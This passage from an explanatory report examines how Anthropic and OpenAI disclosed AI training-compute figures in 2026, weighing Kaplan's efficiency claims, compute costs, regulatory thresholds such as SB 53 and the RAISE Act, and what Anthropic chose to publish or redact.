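In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) mentions a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning. But Vladimir Nesov replied there that the word "most" in Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest models having used more. Anthropic gave a ceiling for an unnamed group of models without giving a figure for any one model, so nobody can plot any of them on a chart.

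Kaplan attributed the low totals to algorithmic progress, which he said has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one run. Ho and colleagues' figures support a milder version of this claim. They found that capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and that better methods alone would have added about 0.3, a little over half.

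Both could be right, because the outside estimate depends on knowing how much compute the models used. Suppose outsiders estimated the compute for last year's best model correctly but put this year's at three times the true figure. They would measure a sixfold gain in efficiency when the real gain was 18-fold. If public estimates of compute have become steadily more inflated, efficiency has risen faster than outsiders think. Kaplan didn't publish the figures needed to settle this, and Epoch AI doesn't seem to have responded by 5 December, the day after his post.

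Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, assuming for illustration that chips perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. A single run would therefore be a small part of that spending, though much of the rest pays for serving customers.

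The argument that the measurements were no longer useful is stronger now than it was in 2020. Kaplan now says that loss tracks a model's power far better than training compute does. A lab today might reasonably decide that another chart of training runs would mislead people, but that decision would have been much less reasonable when GPT-3 had just shown what a larger run could do.

### What they released and what they kept

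Anthropic's disclosure also had a policy purpose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations, and Anthropic had been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another former member of the Foresight team, acknowledged that publishing the figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important for continued secrecy. He said the lower threshold would probably cover more of Anthropic's own models because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. That makes the request less self-serving, though the claim of greater efficiency also promotes the company.

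The 2026 releases only partly support the explanation that OpenAI stopped because people left. Two people from the old Foresight team were behind Anthropic's, which fits the idea that the interest in measurement left with them. But OpenAI published first, without them, so it evidently had people who could measure a trend and a senior sponsor who wanted to publish it.

They also show that worry about a race can lead a lab to withhold information as well as publish it. Pachocki and Kaplan published because they feared that AI was advancing too fast and wanted shared measures for slowing it down. Anthropic had the same worry about revealing methods, so it withheld information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that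 could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk.

Anthropic had published other internal figures earlier in the year. *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added snapshots of how much of Anthropic's research was done by AI, how well people oversaw its AI agents and how it divided its compute. In each case the company chose what to measure and when to publish the results.

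Outsiders can only partly check these releases. They can test released models, but they can't rerun Anthropic's loss measurements. Anthropic's capability index adapts the public one that grew out of Ho and colleagues' method. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic on why it credits human researchers for the jump. Anthropic's most direct evidence was its interviews with those researchers, which it called "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

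Google doesn't seem to have published a comparable curve by early December 2026. It faces much the same competition as OpenAI and Anthropic, so competition alone can't explain why those two released their figures and Google didn't.
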